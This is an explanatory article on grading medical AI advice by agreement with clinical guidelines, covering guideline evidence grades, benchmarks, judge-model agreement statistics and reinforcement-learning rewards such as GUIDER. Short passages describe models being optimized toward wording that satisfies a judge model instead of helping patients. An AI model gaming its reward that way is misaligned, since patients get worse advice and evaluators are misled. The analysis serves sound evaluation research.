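# Scoring AI medical advice by agreement with clinical guidelines, and how strong the evidence behind guidelines is

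## What clinical guidelines are and why AI advice is scored against them

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which a professional society or health body recommends how to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. Doctors have used guidelines for decades, and researchers now also use them to test medical AI. They give a language model a patient's case and check whether its advice agrees with what a particular guideline recommends for that patient. This agreement is usually called guideline concordance, or adherence, and some developers also train models to increase it. The advice is ultimately meant to improve patients' health, but researchers rarely observe whether it does, so they measure concordance instead.

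Scoring AI advice against guidelines is widespread. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 789 published evaluations of language models that were at least nominally about treatment. In 702 of them (89 percent), the evaluators treated guidelines or human opinion as the truth. That count combines the two, so it does not give the share for guidelines alone. Only 16 of the studies they examined were reusable treatment benchmarks that drew on actual patient outcomes.

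### From studies to a recommendation

Specialty societies, disease advocacy groups, government-backed panels, health plans and commercial companies have produced thousands of guidelines, which vary widely in quality, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). The Institute, an adviser to the US government on health, wanted to reserve the name for recommendations based on a systematic review (finding and appraising the relevant studies under rules fixed in advance) and on a weighing of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. The motives for producing guidelines have been practical as well as scientific. In 1989, Congress created a federal agency to study what works in health care and gave it a role in writing guidelines, partly in response to rising costs and to doctors treating the same condition in very different ways.

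The *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) turn studies into heart guidelines. A standing committee oversees roughly 20 topics and appoints a writing committee for each guideline. The writing committee includes cardiologists and other experts, at least one patient or lay representative, and, where needed, methodologists and statisticians. The writers define each question by population, intervention, comparator and outcome, such as whether adding an SGLT2 inhibitor (a type of drug also used for diabetes) to usual treatment reduces hospital stays and deaths in patients whose weakened hearts pump out too little blood. One member searches the literature with a librarian's help, summarizes the pivotal studies in an evidence table and drafts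 a recommendation. Outside reviewers comment on the draft, the full committee debates it over a few days, and then the members without relevant ties to industry vote anonymously.

A recommendation needs more than 75 percent of the votes to pass, up from just over half before the latest revision of the manual. The committee drops a draft that fails three times. It publishes no minority report, so neither a person nor an AI model can tell from the finished guideline whether a recommendation was unanimous or a fifth of the panel rejected it.

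The committee says it aims to define practices that suit "most patients in most circumstances", and the manual states that the result does not replace clinical judgment. Insurers and regulators also read guidelines, and health systems turn them into performance measures. In that sense, scoring by agreement with guidelines is older than medical AI. The *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis*, for example, treats adherence to a strong recommendation as a possible indicator of a clinician's quality.

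### Strength and certainty

Most guideline panels give a recommendation two grades. The strength of recommendation is how firmly the panel tells clinicians to act, and the certainty of evidence is how much confidence the underlying studies justify. The ACC/AHA committees call the strength grade a class and the certainty grade a level. The top level depends on randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the treatment.

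| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Class 1 (strong) | Benefit greatly outweighs risk |
| Class 2a (moderate) | Benefit most likely outweighs risk |
| Class 2b (weak) | Benefit at least matches risk, but may not outweigh it |
| Class 3: No Benefit (moderate) | Benefit and risk are equal |
| Class 3: Harm (strong) | Risk outweighs benefit |
| Level A | High-quality evidence from more than one randomized trial, from pooled analyses of such trials, or from a trial that high-quality patient registries corroborate |
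| Level B-R | Moderate-quality evidence from randomized trials |
| Level B-NR | Moderate-quality evidence from well-designed studies without randomization |
| Level C-LD | Limited data: studies with flaws of design or execution |
| Level C-EO | Expert opinion from clinical experience |

Committees set the class and the level independently, so any class can go with any level. The American Heart Association's *Applying Class of Recommendation and Level of Evidence to Clinical Strategies* (2019) says that Level C does not mean a recommendation is weak, because many important questions are hard to study in trials and clinicians may still clearly agree that a treatment works.

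Outside cardiology the most widely used scheme is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Alhazzani and Guyatt (2018), in *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future*, put the number of organisations using it at more than 100. Under the procedure that Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, describe, a panel first lists the outcomes that matter to patients and rates the importance of each from 1 to 9. It then grades the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Five things can pull the grade down: bias in the studies, results that conflict, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. A very large effect can push it up, as can an effect that grows with the dose, or a case where the likely biases would have hidden the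 benefit instead of creating it. Only after this does the panel decide whether its recommendation is strong or weak. (Many panels now write "conditional" for "weak".)

A recommendation can be strong even when the evidence behind it is weak, as with antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No randomized trial has compared giving antibiotics quickly with delaying them, so the evidence is observational, and Schünemann and colleagues rate it as low quality. They would still expect a panel to recommend rapid antibiotics strongly, because the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks for most patients. High-quality trials show that staying on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, makes another clot less likely in patients who have had one unexplained clot in a deep vein. But it also causes more bleeding and is inconvenient. Sensible patients will choose differently,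 so the recommendation should be weak even though the evidence is excellent.

Unlike the ACC/AHA scheme, GRADE uses the certainty of the evidence to help determine the strength of a recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, with exceptions only in special circumstances. MAGICapp's help page for guideline writers, *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* (2025), describes these exceptions as cases in which a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

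Both grades affect how to interpret a concordance score. All or almost all informed patients would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but "a substantial number would not", in the words of the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline*. A grader who counts every departure from a conditional recommendation as an error will therefore mark down advice that suits many patients. A grader who checks only for a match will also give the same credit for following a recommendation based on expert opinion as for following one based on several large trials.

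### The legal position

Guidelines carry limited weight in court. Kaul and Khurshid write that in the United States no guideline binds a physician, professionally or legally. Departing from a guideline does not in itself show malpractice, though following one may help to excuse a doctor who is sued for it. This asymmetry comes from a restatement of malpractice law approved in 2024 by members of the American Law Institute, a private body that sets out legal principles for courts to consider.

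*In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who tells a low-risk patient that she can skip her yearly mammogram. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a government-backed panel, advises that women at ordinary risk of breast cancer need screening no more often than every two years. The patient is found to have stage 3 cancer 20 months after her last scan, and she sues with an expert witness who prefers annual scans. The doctor can get the dispute before a jury just by showing that the advice followed the Task Force's recommendation. If the patient has no expert and cites only the American Cancer Society's recommendation of annual scans, her claim fails for lack of evidence.

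Hall treats the two sides differently because more than one approach is often reasonable, and because guidelines often describe ideal care rather than the minimum a doctor owes. Two prominent plaintiffs' lawyers, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, call the rule unfair and say that case law does not support it. Hall answers that compliance is only evidence, which the patient can rebut, and that the patient already had the burden of proving negligence. The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA) likewise tells doctors that a guideline alone does not necessarily settle the standard of care, but advises them to document their reasons for departing from one.

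Kaul and Khurshid conclude that an AI system that relies on guidelines may produce reasoning that is "merely defensible rather than accurate". Hospitals and developers have good reason to want defensible answers, but patients also need those answers to be right.

### Why patient outcomes rarely serve as the score

Scoring advice by what happens to patients sounds better but is much harder than scoring it against guidelines. In the warfarin example, a second clot may come years later or never, so a developer who wants to grade a model this month cannot wait for it. If a clot does come, the advice is only one of the causes, along with the patient's other illnesses and whether she takes the tablets. Schünemann and colleagues note that researchers often don't study the outcomes patients care about most, and many studies instead use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a laboratory value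 that stands in for an outcome patients feel.

Waiting longer would not solve the deepest problem, which is that nobody ever sees both what happens to a patient who follows advice A and what would have happened to the same patient under advice B. The benefit of A over B is the difference between those two outcomes. If a patient stays well on warfarin, she might have stayed well without it. Clinicians face the same limit, as Kaul and Khurshid point out, so they can learn only so much about treatment from experience alone. This also makes a doctor's opinion a weaker check on a guideline than it might seem.

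Randomized trials get around this by comparing average outcomes across groups, but they can require thousands of patients. If a drug lowers the five-year risk of stroke from 10 percent to 8 percent, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No developer can run such a trial for each answer a model gives.

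Kaul and Khurshid think developers could still make far more use of outcomes. They propose training models on long-term patient records and testing whether the models can predict the results of completed trials. But they concede that most record databases are not ready for training AI at scale. A guideline, by contrast, already exists as text, and a grader can check an answer against it in seconds.

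### What a guideline score takes for granted

Evaluators usually check an answer against guidelines using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A rubric for a sepsis case might award five points for advising immediate antibiotics and three for sending the patient to hospital. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. Doctors would take a long time to grade thousands of answers, so many evaluators use a judge model, a language model that checks whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI's HealthBench works this way, using criteria that clinicians wrote.

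The same number can also be used as a reward in training, which means the model is adjusted to increase it. Concordance is then a proxy for patient benefit, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

Anyone who reads a high concordance score as a sign of good advice relies on a chain of five assumptions, and each is a question for evidence:

1. Is the recommendation right on average? Patients of the kind the panel had in mind must do better, as a group, when their doctors follow it. The Institute of Medicine found that recommendations often rest on low-quality evidence or expert opinion.
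2. Do the guideline bodies agree? On mammograms, advice that matches the Task Force contradicts the American Cancer Society, so the score depends on whose document the grader picked.
3. Is the text current? Guidelines take years to write, and trials keep reporting in the meantime. The ACC/AHA now has a committee that watches for new evidence after publication, and Otto and colleagues allow it to use language models in the search.
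4. Does the recommendation fit this patient? Evidence on people with several illnesses at once is often missing, and many guidelines do not address them.
5. Does the score survive being optimized? A training procedure favours whatever raises the reward. That may be better advice, or it may be wording that satisfies the judge model and does nothing for the patient.

Good evidence on one of these questions cannot make up for a failure on another. For example, a flawless trial does not help a patient it would have excluded, and a model can exploit flaws in its judge even when the guideline is up to date. Modest doubts also add up. If each of the five assumptions held independently in 90 percent of cases, all five would hold in only 59 percent.

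## Benchmark studies of how closely AI systems follow guidelines

Researchers compared medical AI with expert opinion well before language models arrived. In the 2010s, hospitals checked the treatments that IBM's Watson for Oncology suggested against the decisions of their tumour boards, the panels of specialists who plan cancer care. Recent benchmarks mostly use an answer key or a judge model instead. Results depend heavily on the task. In one benchmark from November 2026, ten AI systems correctly answered almost every question about what guidelines contain, but all ten earned less than half the available points when interpreting a real patient's laboratory report.

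### From guideline text to test conversation

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CPGBench, which is several times larger than earlier benchmarks of this kind. The researchers collected 6,115 documents from health departments, medical societies and guideline platforms. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, to remove position papers and consensus statements, and kept the 3,418 remaining guidelines from 2015 or later. GPT-4o then extracted 32,155 recommendations, recording the strength, level of evidence, relevant situation and recommended action for each. For every recommendation, another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a conversation in which a simulated clinician eventually gives a patient the recommended advice.

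The researchers use each conversation in two tests. In the detection test, the model being evaluated reads the whole conversation, picks out any clinical recommendation in it, and names the guideline it comes from. In the adherence test, the researchers cut the conversation just before the clinician gives the recommended advice, so it ends with a message from the patient. The model writes the next reply without being told to follow a guideline. GPT-4o then scores the reply 1 if it includes the recommendation and 0 if it does not.

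The eight models that Tan and colleagues tested came out between April 2024 and August 2025:

| Model | Detected the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2 (32B) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
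| Huatuo-o1 (7B) | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between the first and last columns as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. This probably overstates the models' knowledge, because the detection test includes the recommendation in the conversation. A model can find it by reading carefully, even if the guideline wasn't in its training data. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest detection score, but it may have benefited from having written the conversations. Naming the guideline is a better test of memory, and every model succeeded less than a third of the time.

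An adherence score of 0 does not necessarily mean the model gave bad advice. It may have asked the patient another question first or made a different sensible suggestion. The adherence rate also doesn't account for how strong each recommendation is. Still, the models did slightly worse on 6,632 recommendations where an omission or error could cause death or severe harm within days. GPT-5's adherence fell from 63.2 to 61.3 percent and Llama 3's from 21.8 to 16.7 percent.

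The judge can also score replies too highly. The researchers read 20 GPT-4o replies that the judge had counted as following guidelines published after the model's release. Some of the recommendations repeated older ones, such as yearly flu vaccination, and others needed no special knowledge. But one guideline recommended tebentafusp, a drug for advanced melanoma of the eye, and GPT-4o's reply said only that newer treatments "like immunotherapy or targeted treatments" might be options. The judge counted this as adherent because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy, even though the reply didn't tell a patient which drug to ask about.

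Partial matches like this one are common. Human graders, who could give half marks, gave them to about 44 percent of the replies they checked. The judge could give only 0 or 1, so a model's score on these replies depends on whether the judge rounds up or down. It passed 43 percent of them. Tan and colleagues report substantial agreement between the judge and the human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), but they calculated it only from replies that the humans had marked clearly right or clearly wrong.

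### Answer keys, open questions and drug lists

Multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the questions in *MedGUIDE* from the decision trees in guidelines by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres. They listed every path from the first decision to a final recommendation in 55 trees covering 17 cancers, and language models then wrote a patient description to fit each path. The correct answer is the recommendation at the end of that path, and the wrong answers are the other final recommendations in the same tree. They kept 7,747 of 16,000 questions after filtering for quality.

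This design gives every question a definite answer, but Li and colleagues left out trees with loops or ambiguous endings, which are likely to be the harder parts of a guideline to follow. Some questions also reveal the answer. The example in the paper asks what treatment a man with relapsed leukaemia should have next, after stating that the plan is to start six cycles of arsenic trioxide, which is the correct option.

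GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did best of the 25 models on MedGUIDE, while all the models built for medicine did poorly. Li and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most of the medical models were adapted from older general models that are weak at following instructions. The models' MedGUIDE ranking was close to their ranking on an established test of medical knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.85) and fairly close to their ranking on a test of following instructions (0.71).

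More recent MedGUIDE scores exist only for small models. In October 2026, Lu, Guo and colleagues reported in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* that, when given the guideline's content, Qwen3-8B chose the right option 69 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 67 percent. Extra deliberation did not reliably help. A system in which several copies of the model discuss each case raised Qwen's score by less than a point and cut Llama's by more than ten, while using about ten times as many model calls as the researchers' own method.

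In that method, the language model only extracts the facts the guideline needs from the patient's record, and a conventional program then applies the guideline's rules. On another guideline benchmark, MEGA-CDP, this raised agreement with the guideline's conclusion from 83 to 96 percent for Qwen and from 74 to 92 percent for Llama. The gains on MedGUIDE were small because several options can remain open after the rules have been applied. A model can therefore lose adherence points through errors in applying rules, which conventional software can prevent. Errors in reading the record are harder to fix. When Lu and colleagues tried their method on lung cancer cases, it found the exact cancer stage in at most 32 percent of them.

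Open questions are closer to how people use these models. *Autonomous medical evaluation for guideline adherence of large language models* (Fast, Adams and colleagues, 2024) presents the AMEGA benchmark, which has 20 patient cases with 135 open questions and 1,337 weighted criteria. GPT-4 scored highest of 17 models, with 41.9 points out of 50, while a recent medical graduate scored 25.8. Only one person took the test, but few guideline benchmarks include any human score.

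Such scores go out of date quickly. In *Rapid improvement in ability of AI to reason using clinical guidelines*, Khattak and Townend (2026) wrote 201 scenarios from 43 guidelines of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. They told 17 models to recommend drugs strictly according to NICE. Their F1 score combines the share of the model's drugs that were correct with the share of the correct drugs that the model named. The best model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 32.1 percent. GPT-4 Turbo, the best from 2023, scored 45.7 percent, and o1-preview, from 2024, scored 73.0 percent. When the study came out in January 2026, its top-scoring model was already more than a year old.

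Khattak and Townend also gave models the latest recommendations to read while they answered, which improved the scores of all the newest models. But even the best models did worse on patients with several conditions, and they occasionally suggested dangerous treatments. F1 counts a dangerous extra drug the same as a harmless one, as one wrong item on the list.

### Knowing a guideline and using it

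The most recent scores come from Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark that Zhao, Yang and colleagues describe in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026). It has three levels, and the model gets less help at each level than at the one before.

| Level | What the model receives | Items | Range of scores, ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
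| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question about a named guideline | 319 | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios | A stated clinical question with all the facts needed to answer it | 852 | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | A patient's full laboratory report, with no problem pointed out | 365 | 0.182 to 0.447 |

As usual, the score is the share of rubric points an answer earns, except that an answer with a safety-critical error scores zero. Most of the systems were released between February and September 2026. On the real-world scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) scored 0.313 and the Chinese medical model Baichuan-M4 (June 2026) scored 0.374. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians that the researchers used in May 2026, scored highest, at 0.447. Zhao and colleagues did not test any Claude or Gemini model, or OpenAI's GPT-6.

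At the first level, the weakest system got 311 of 319 questions right and the strongest got 318, so lack of access to guideline content does not explain the later low scores. On the laboratory reports, the systems earned on average 77 percent of the points for spotting the relevant facts, but only 17 percent for matching those facts to the right evidence and 16 percent for recommending the next steps the physicians wanted.

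Part of this drop comes from the rubric. To earn the points for matching evidence, an answer had to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompts only asked for an interpretation of the case. A system could reach the right conclusion and still lose those points, and it might get no credit for relying on an equivalent international guideline. The prompts may also have led some systems to leave out next steps. The score for applying a rule to the patient, which averaged 37 percent, is a better sign of real difficulty. Systems varied widely on this score, with OpenEvidence earning 70 percent.

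Zhao and colleagues did not give physicians the test, so a score such as 0.447 is hard to judge. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), another Chinese benchmark, suggests that physicians might not score very highly either. It has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded them. The answers met only 34 percent of the criteria. Eleven leading models from around early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, met between 39.6 and 52.1 percent.

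This suggests that a long checklist describes an adequate answer poorly. A doctor may leave out a dozen points because the patient doesn't need them, and each omission lowers the score as much as missing the diagnosis. It does not establish that the models give better advice than doctors. GPT-5.1 graded the models, while people graded the physicians, many of whom were still in training. Zheng and colleagues had also removed cases on which earlier models scored above 50 percent, which lowers the models' scores.

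### When clinicians write the criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, appears to avoid guidelines, since its criteria come from clinicians. Each of its 5,000 conversations has its own criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), an answer loses points for each negative criterion it meets, but only positive criteria count towards the points available. A result below zero becomes zero.

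One HealthBench example concerns a patient with haemophilia whose joint is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for telling the user to call for emergency help at once, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving the dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it doesn't tell the user to call for help. An answer that recommended fluids, but left out the emergency call and the dose, earned 7 points and lost 10. Its total was −3 out of a possible 25, which is scored as zero. Weighting lets HealthBench treat a dangerous omission as worse than a missing detail, which ClinConsensus cannot do because its 30 criteria count equally.

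OpenAI also selected 1,000 especially difficult conversations for a set called HealthBench Hard. In results that Ravichandran and colleagues updated in February 2026, GPT-5 scored 0.46 on this set, and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.40 and 0.42. The researchers work for Synduct and report a score of 0.68 for the company's own clinical assistant, DR. INFO.

Longer answers tend to score higher on rubrics because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Zhao and colleagues measured this on Med Evidence Bench by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same cases. Scores rose by about 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. Adjusting for length didn't change the ranking on real-world scenarios, but on standardized scenarios it moved Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, whose answers there were nearly three times as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, out of second place. Some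 of the gain from length may be genuine, since a detailed answer can contain more useful advice, but the rubric doesn't measure whether a patient would read it all.

In 2026 OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria and 525 conversations started by medical professionals. Kaul and Khurshid used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to search guidelines and similar authoritative documents for a passage supporting each criterion, and then inspected the results by hand. They set aside 150 criteria about nonclinical matters such as formatting. Of the remaining 985 criteria, 881 had direct support in a document. After allowing for mistakes by the search model, they estimated that about 86 percent had such support.

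So a benchmark written by clinicians is still mostly a test of agreement with guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts facing an abstract grading task rely on the official documents and leave out what they have learned from practice. They point to large studies in which only about 55 to 60 percent of real care followed guidelines. The comparison is loose, because care can also depart from a guideline for reasons such as forgetfulness, lack of time or a patient's refusal. A clinician may also have written a criterion from experience that happens to match the guideline. Either way, the clinicians' criteria are not an independent check on the guidelines.

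In 28 cases, the criterion contradicted the guideline that Kaul and Khurshid checked it against. A model that followed the guideline would lose points on HealthBench Professional but gain them on a benchmark such as CPGBench. The clinician who wrote the criterion may have known about newer evidence or made a mistake. Neither benchmark includes information that could show whether the clinician or the guideline is right.

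### Agreement and accuracy in judge models

Every rubric score also depends on the judge. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, and to check it, clinicians labelled whether answers met particular criteria, giving 60,896 labels in all. About 91 percent of the labels come from examples that exactly two clinicians had looked at. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 examples in which the question was whether an answer was factually accurate:

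| | GPT-4.1 passed the answer | GPT-4.1 failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians passed it | 3,175 | 221 | 3,396 |
| The clinicians disagreed | 1,050 | 208 | 1,258 |
| Both clinicians failed it | 246 | 205 | 451 |
| Total | 4,471 | 634 | 5,105 |

The two clinicians gave the same verdict on 3,847 answers (3,396 plus 451), or 75.4 percent. GPT-4.1 would match a randomly picked one of the two on 4,009 answers on average, or 78.5 percent. That total includes the 3,380 answers where all three gave the same verdict (3,175 plus 205). The other 629 are half of the answers on which the clinicians disagreed, since GPT-4.1 necessarily matched one of them each time. By this count, GPT-4.1 as a judge agrees with clinicians slightly more often than they agree with each other.

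None of this shows how often GPT-4.1 was right, because the only check on its answers was clinicians' opinions. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate this with two imaginary answer keys. In both, the verdict is correct whenever all three agree.

- Suppose GPT-4.1 was wrong every other time. Its accuracy is then 3,380 out of 5,105, or 66.2 percent. The clinicians were both right on the 467 answers where they jointly opposed GPT-4.1, and one of them was right each time they disagreed. That makes them about 88 percent accurate.
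- Suppose instead that GPT-4.1 was always right. Its accuracy is 100 percent, and the clinicians' is 78.5 percent.

Both keys fit the table perfectly, but they are extremes. The truth probably lies between them, and its exact position cannot be determined from the agreement figures alone.

The table also shows that when both clinicians found a factual error, GPT-4.1 passed the answer in 246 of 451 cases, or 55 percent. This is hard to see in the overall agreement rate because most of the answers were good. A judge that passed every answer would have matched a randomly picked clinician 78.8 percent of the time, marginally more often than GPT-4.1 did. Evaluators can guard against this with macro-F1, a statistic that gives equal weight to the criteria that answers meet and those they miss, so a judge that passed everything would score badly. But macro-F1 also compares the judge with human opinion,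 so it cannot measure accuracy either.

Zhao and colleagues used macro-F1 to check their judge model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. It scored 0.930 against the majority view of three physicians, who averaged 0.904 when compared with one another in a similar way. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one model's answers to the real-world scenarios. The physicians agreed least about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, the judgment that matters most for treatment. Zhao and colleagues also note that a judge model may share biases with the models it grades, and that agreement with physicians does not rule this out.

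A lenient judge does limited damage when researchers only want to rank models, provided it is equally lenient to all of them. Leniency is a more serious problem when a developer uses the judge's verdicts as a training reward. If vague advice about immunotherapy earns the same point as naming the right drug, the reward does not favor naming the drug.

Even with a perfect judge, the scores would measure only how well a model knows and applies a text. Suppose a new trial finds that a recommended drug does more harm than good. Until someone rewrites the criterion, a model would still get credit for recommending the drug and none for advising against it. Med Evidence Bench makes the rewriting easier by linking each medical criterion to a particular version of its source. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested this on a revised guideline, and they say that only studies in clinical settings can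 establish whether a system's advice benefits patients.

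## Training experiments that reward agreement with guidelines

Since 2025, several research groups have trained medical models to agree with guidelines, and those that measured agreement found that it rose. In related experiments on medical rubrics, rewards rose while other measures of quality stalled or fell. None of these groups tested whether patients would do better if they followed the advice.

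### From a guideline to a reward

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, usually a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In each training step, the model reads a case and writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A program or a judge model gives each answer a reward, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to make answers with higher rewards more likely.

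GRPO compares each answer only with the others written for the same case. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose a guideline recommends drug A, and an answer earns 1 for recommending it and 0 otherwise. If one answer in four recommends drug A, its advantage is about +1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. If all four recommend it, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

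Developers often train a model to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then refine it with reinforcement learning. Neither stage depends on why a guideline recommends a particular drug.

### Rewarding a match with a rule

In an early experiment, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025) trained a small Llama model to reproduce the American College of Radiology's ratings of when a scan is appropriate. They used about 1,800 ratings covering 30 conditions. In their main design, the reward for a correct rating depended on how closely the model's reasoning resembled the expert panel's, and a wrong rating earned nothing for its reasoning. This improved the model's macro-F1 score by 18 percent over their baseline. But they left out ratings on which the panel had not reached consensus, so the model was not trained on them.

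*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) applies the same idea to many more guidelines by turning recommendations into small computer programs. The researchers started with 37,970 documents and kept 841, all from US sources because recommendations can vary between countries. Language models extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations and converted the usable ones into decision trees and then into code. The 2,793 programs that passed the checks each take facts about a patient, such as age and kidney function, and return what the guideline recommends.

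The researchers use these programs to generate both the questions and the answers. For a factual question, they run a program on an invented patient, and the model has to reach the same output from a description in words. For a counterfactual question, they hide one fact about the patient and change another. Suppose the rule is to treat an infection with penicillin, or with a different antibiotic if the patient is allergic. Mild cases get tablets and severe cases get injections. The researchers tell the model that a patient with a mild infection should get tablets of the other antibiotic, and ask what the advice would be if the infection were severe. The model has to work out that the patient is allergic before it can answer.

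Shen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate worked solutions to both kinds of question and then used reinforcement learning on the factual ones. The reward is 1 if an answer matches the program's output, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if it breaks the required format. The language model that extracted the recommendations also recorded the grade of evidence where the guideline gave one, but the reward doesn't depend on the grade.

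The researchers tested MedGuideX on exam questions and diagnosis, not on guidelines. Its average accuracy across four benchmarks was 58.8 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, the model they started from. On published case reports, it corrected 133 of Qwen's wrong diagnoses and missed 55 that Qwen had got right. Training Qwen on the plain text of guidelines lowered its average to 48.5 percent.

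This is the best sign so far that training on guidelines can teach a model more than to match them, because most of the correct answers came from case reports and hospital records. The gains may be somewhat inflated, since Shen and colleagues chose their training method and final model partly based on results from two of the four benchmarks. A better diagnosis also does not show that the treatment a guideline recommends for it will help the patient.

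### GUIDER: rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can also reach the recommended treatment through bad reasoning, so GUIDER, a training method from October 2026, rewards the reasoning steps as well as the answer. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) calls these steps a decision flow, a sequence of clinical conditions, criteria, decisions and actions taken from a guideline. For a patient with lung cancer, the flow might be "relapse after chemotherapy", then "poor general condition", then "supportive care".

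They identify two difficulties with rewarding flows:

- **Path multiplicity** means that several valid flows can support the same answer. British and Brazilian guidelines, for example, take different steps to the same advice on when to use a sensitive blood test for heart damage. A reward that accepts only one flow penalizes the other.
- **The path-answer gap** means that a valid flow does not guarantee the right answer. A flow may end in a test or an eligibility criterion when the question asks for a treatment. A model can also get the right answer through an invalid flow.

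GUIDER uses one model in two roles. As the controller, the model learns to reproduce a reference flow that comes from the guideline, and it proposes several candidate flows for each case. As the policy, it writes its own flow and final answer without seeing the candidates. The reward for the policy's response is

R = R_ans + λ · R_ans · R_proc

where R_proc, the process reward, is the sum of w_m · s_m · J_m over all the candidate flows.

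| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Total reward for one response |
| R_ans | 1 if the final answer matches the answer key, 0 if not |
| λ | Weight given to the flow, set at 0.2 |
| R_proc | Process reward, for agreement with the candidate flows |
| m | Number of the candidate flow, from 1 to M (M was 4 in the main experiment) |
| s_m | Coverage: the share of the reference flow's steps that candidate m contains, times a scale factor |
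| w_m | Weight of candidate m: exp(s_m/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidates |
| τ | Temperature, set at 0.2; a lower value gives more weight to the candidates with the best coverage |
| J_m | Overlap: the words that the policy's flow shares with candidate m, divided by all the different words in the two flows |

Suppose there are two candidates, with coverage of 1.0 and 0.5, and the policy's flow overlaps with them by 0.6 and 0.3. (Bhatt and Zitnik do not give the scale factor for coverage, so this example takes it as 1.)

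1. The weights are proportional to exp(1.0/0.2), which is 148.4, and exp(0.5/0.2), which is 12.2. After division by their sum they are about 0.92 and 0.08.
2. The process reward is 0.92 × 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.57.
3. If the final answer is right, the total reward is 1 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.57, or about 1.11. If it is wrong, R_ans is 0 and so is the total, however good the flow.

The flow can add at most 0.2 to the reward, but it can still have a large effect on training. If four responses all have the right answer and earn 1.11, 1.09, 1.05 and 1.03, GRPO turns these small differences into advantages of about +1.3, +0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. On cases that the model already answers correctly, it learns only from differences in the flow.

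The formula only partly accounts for path multiplicity, because it weights every candidate by its similarity to a single reference flow. Suppose the second candidate in the example is an equally valid route that shares only half the reference's steps. A response that copied it word for word would gain only 0.08 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.04 from that candidate.

Word overlap is also a crude measure of clinical agreement. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that it can miss equivalent steps that are worded differently. It can also treat different steps as equal, because the calculation drops every word or number of one or two characters. For example, "ECOG PS 1" describes a cancer patient who is nearly fully active and "ECOG PS 3" describes one who spends most of the day in a bed or chair, but the calculation reduces both to "ecog".

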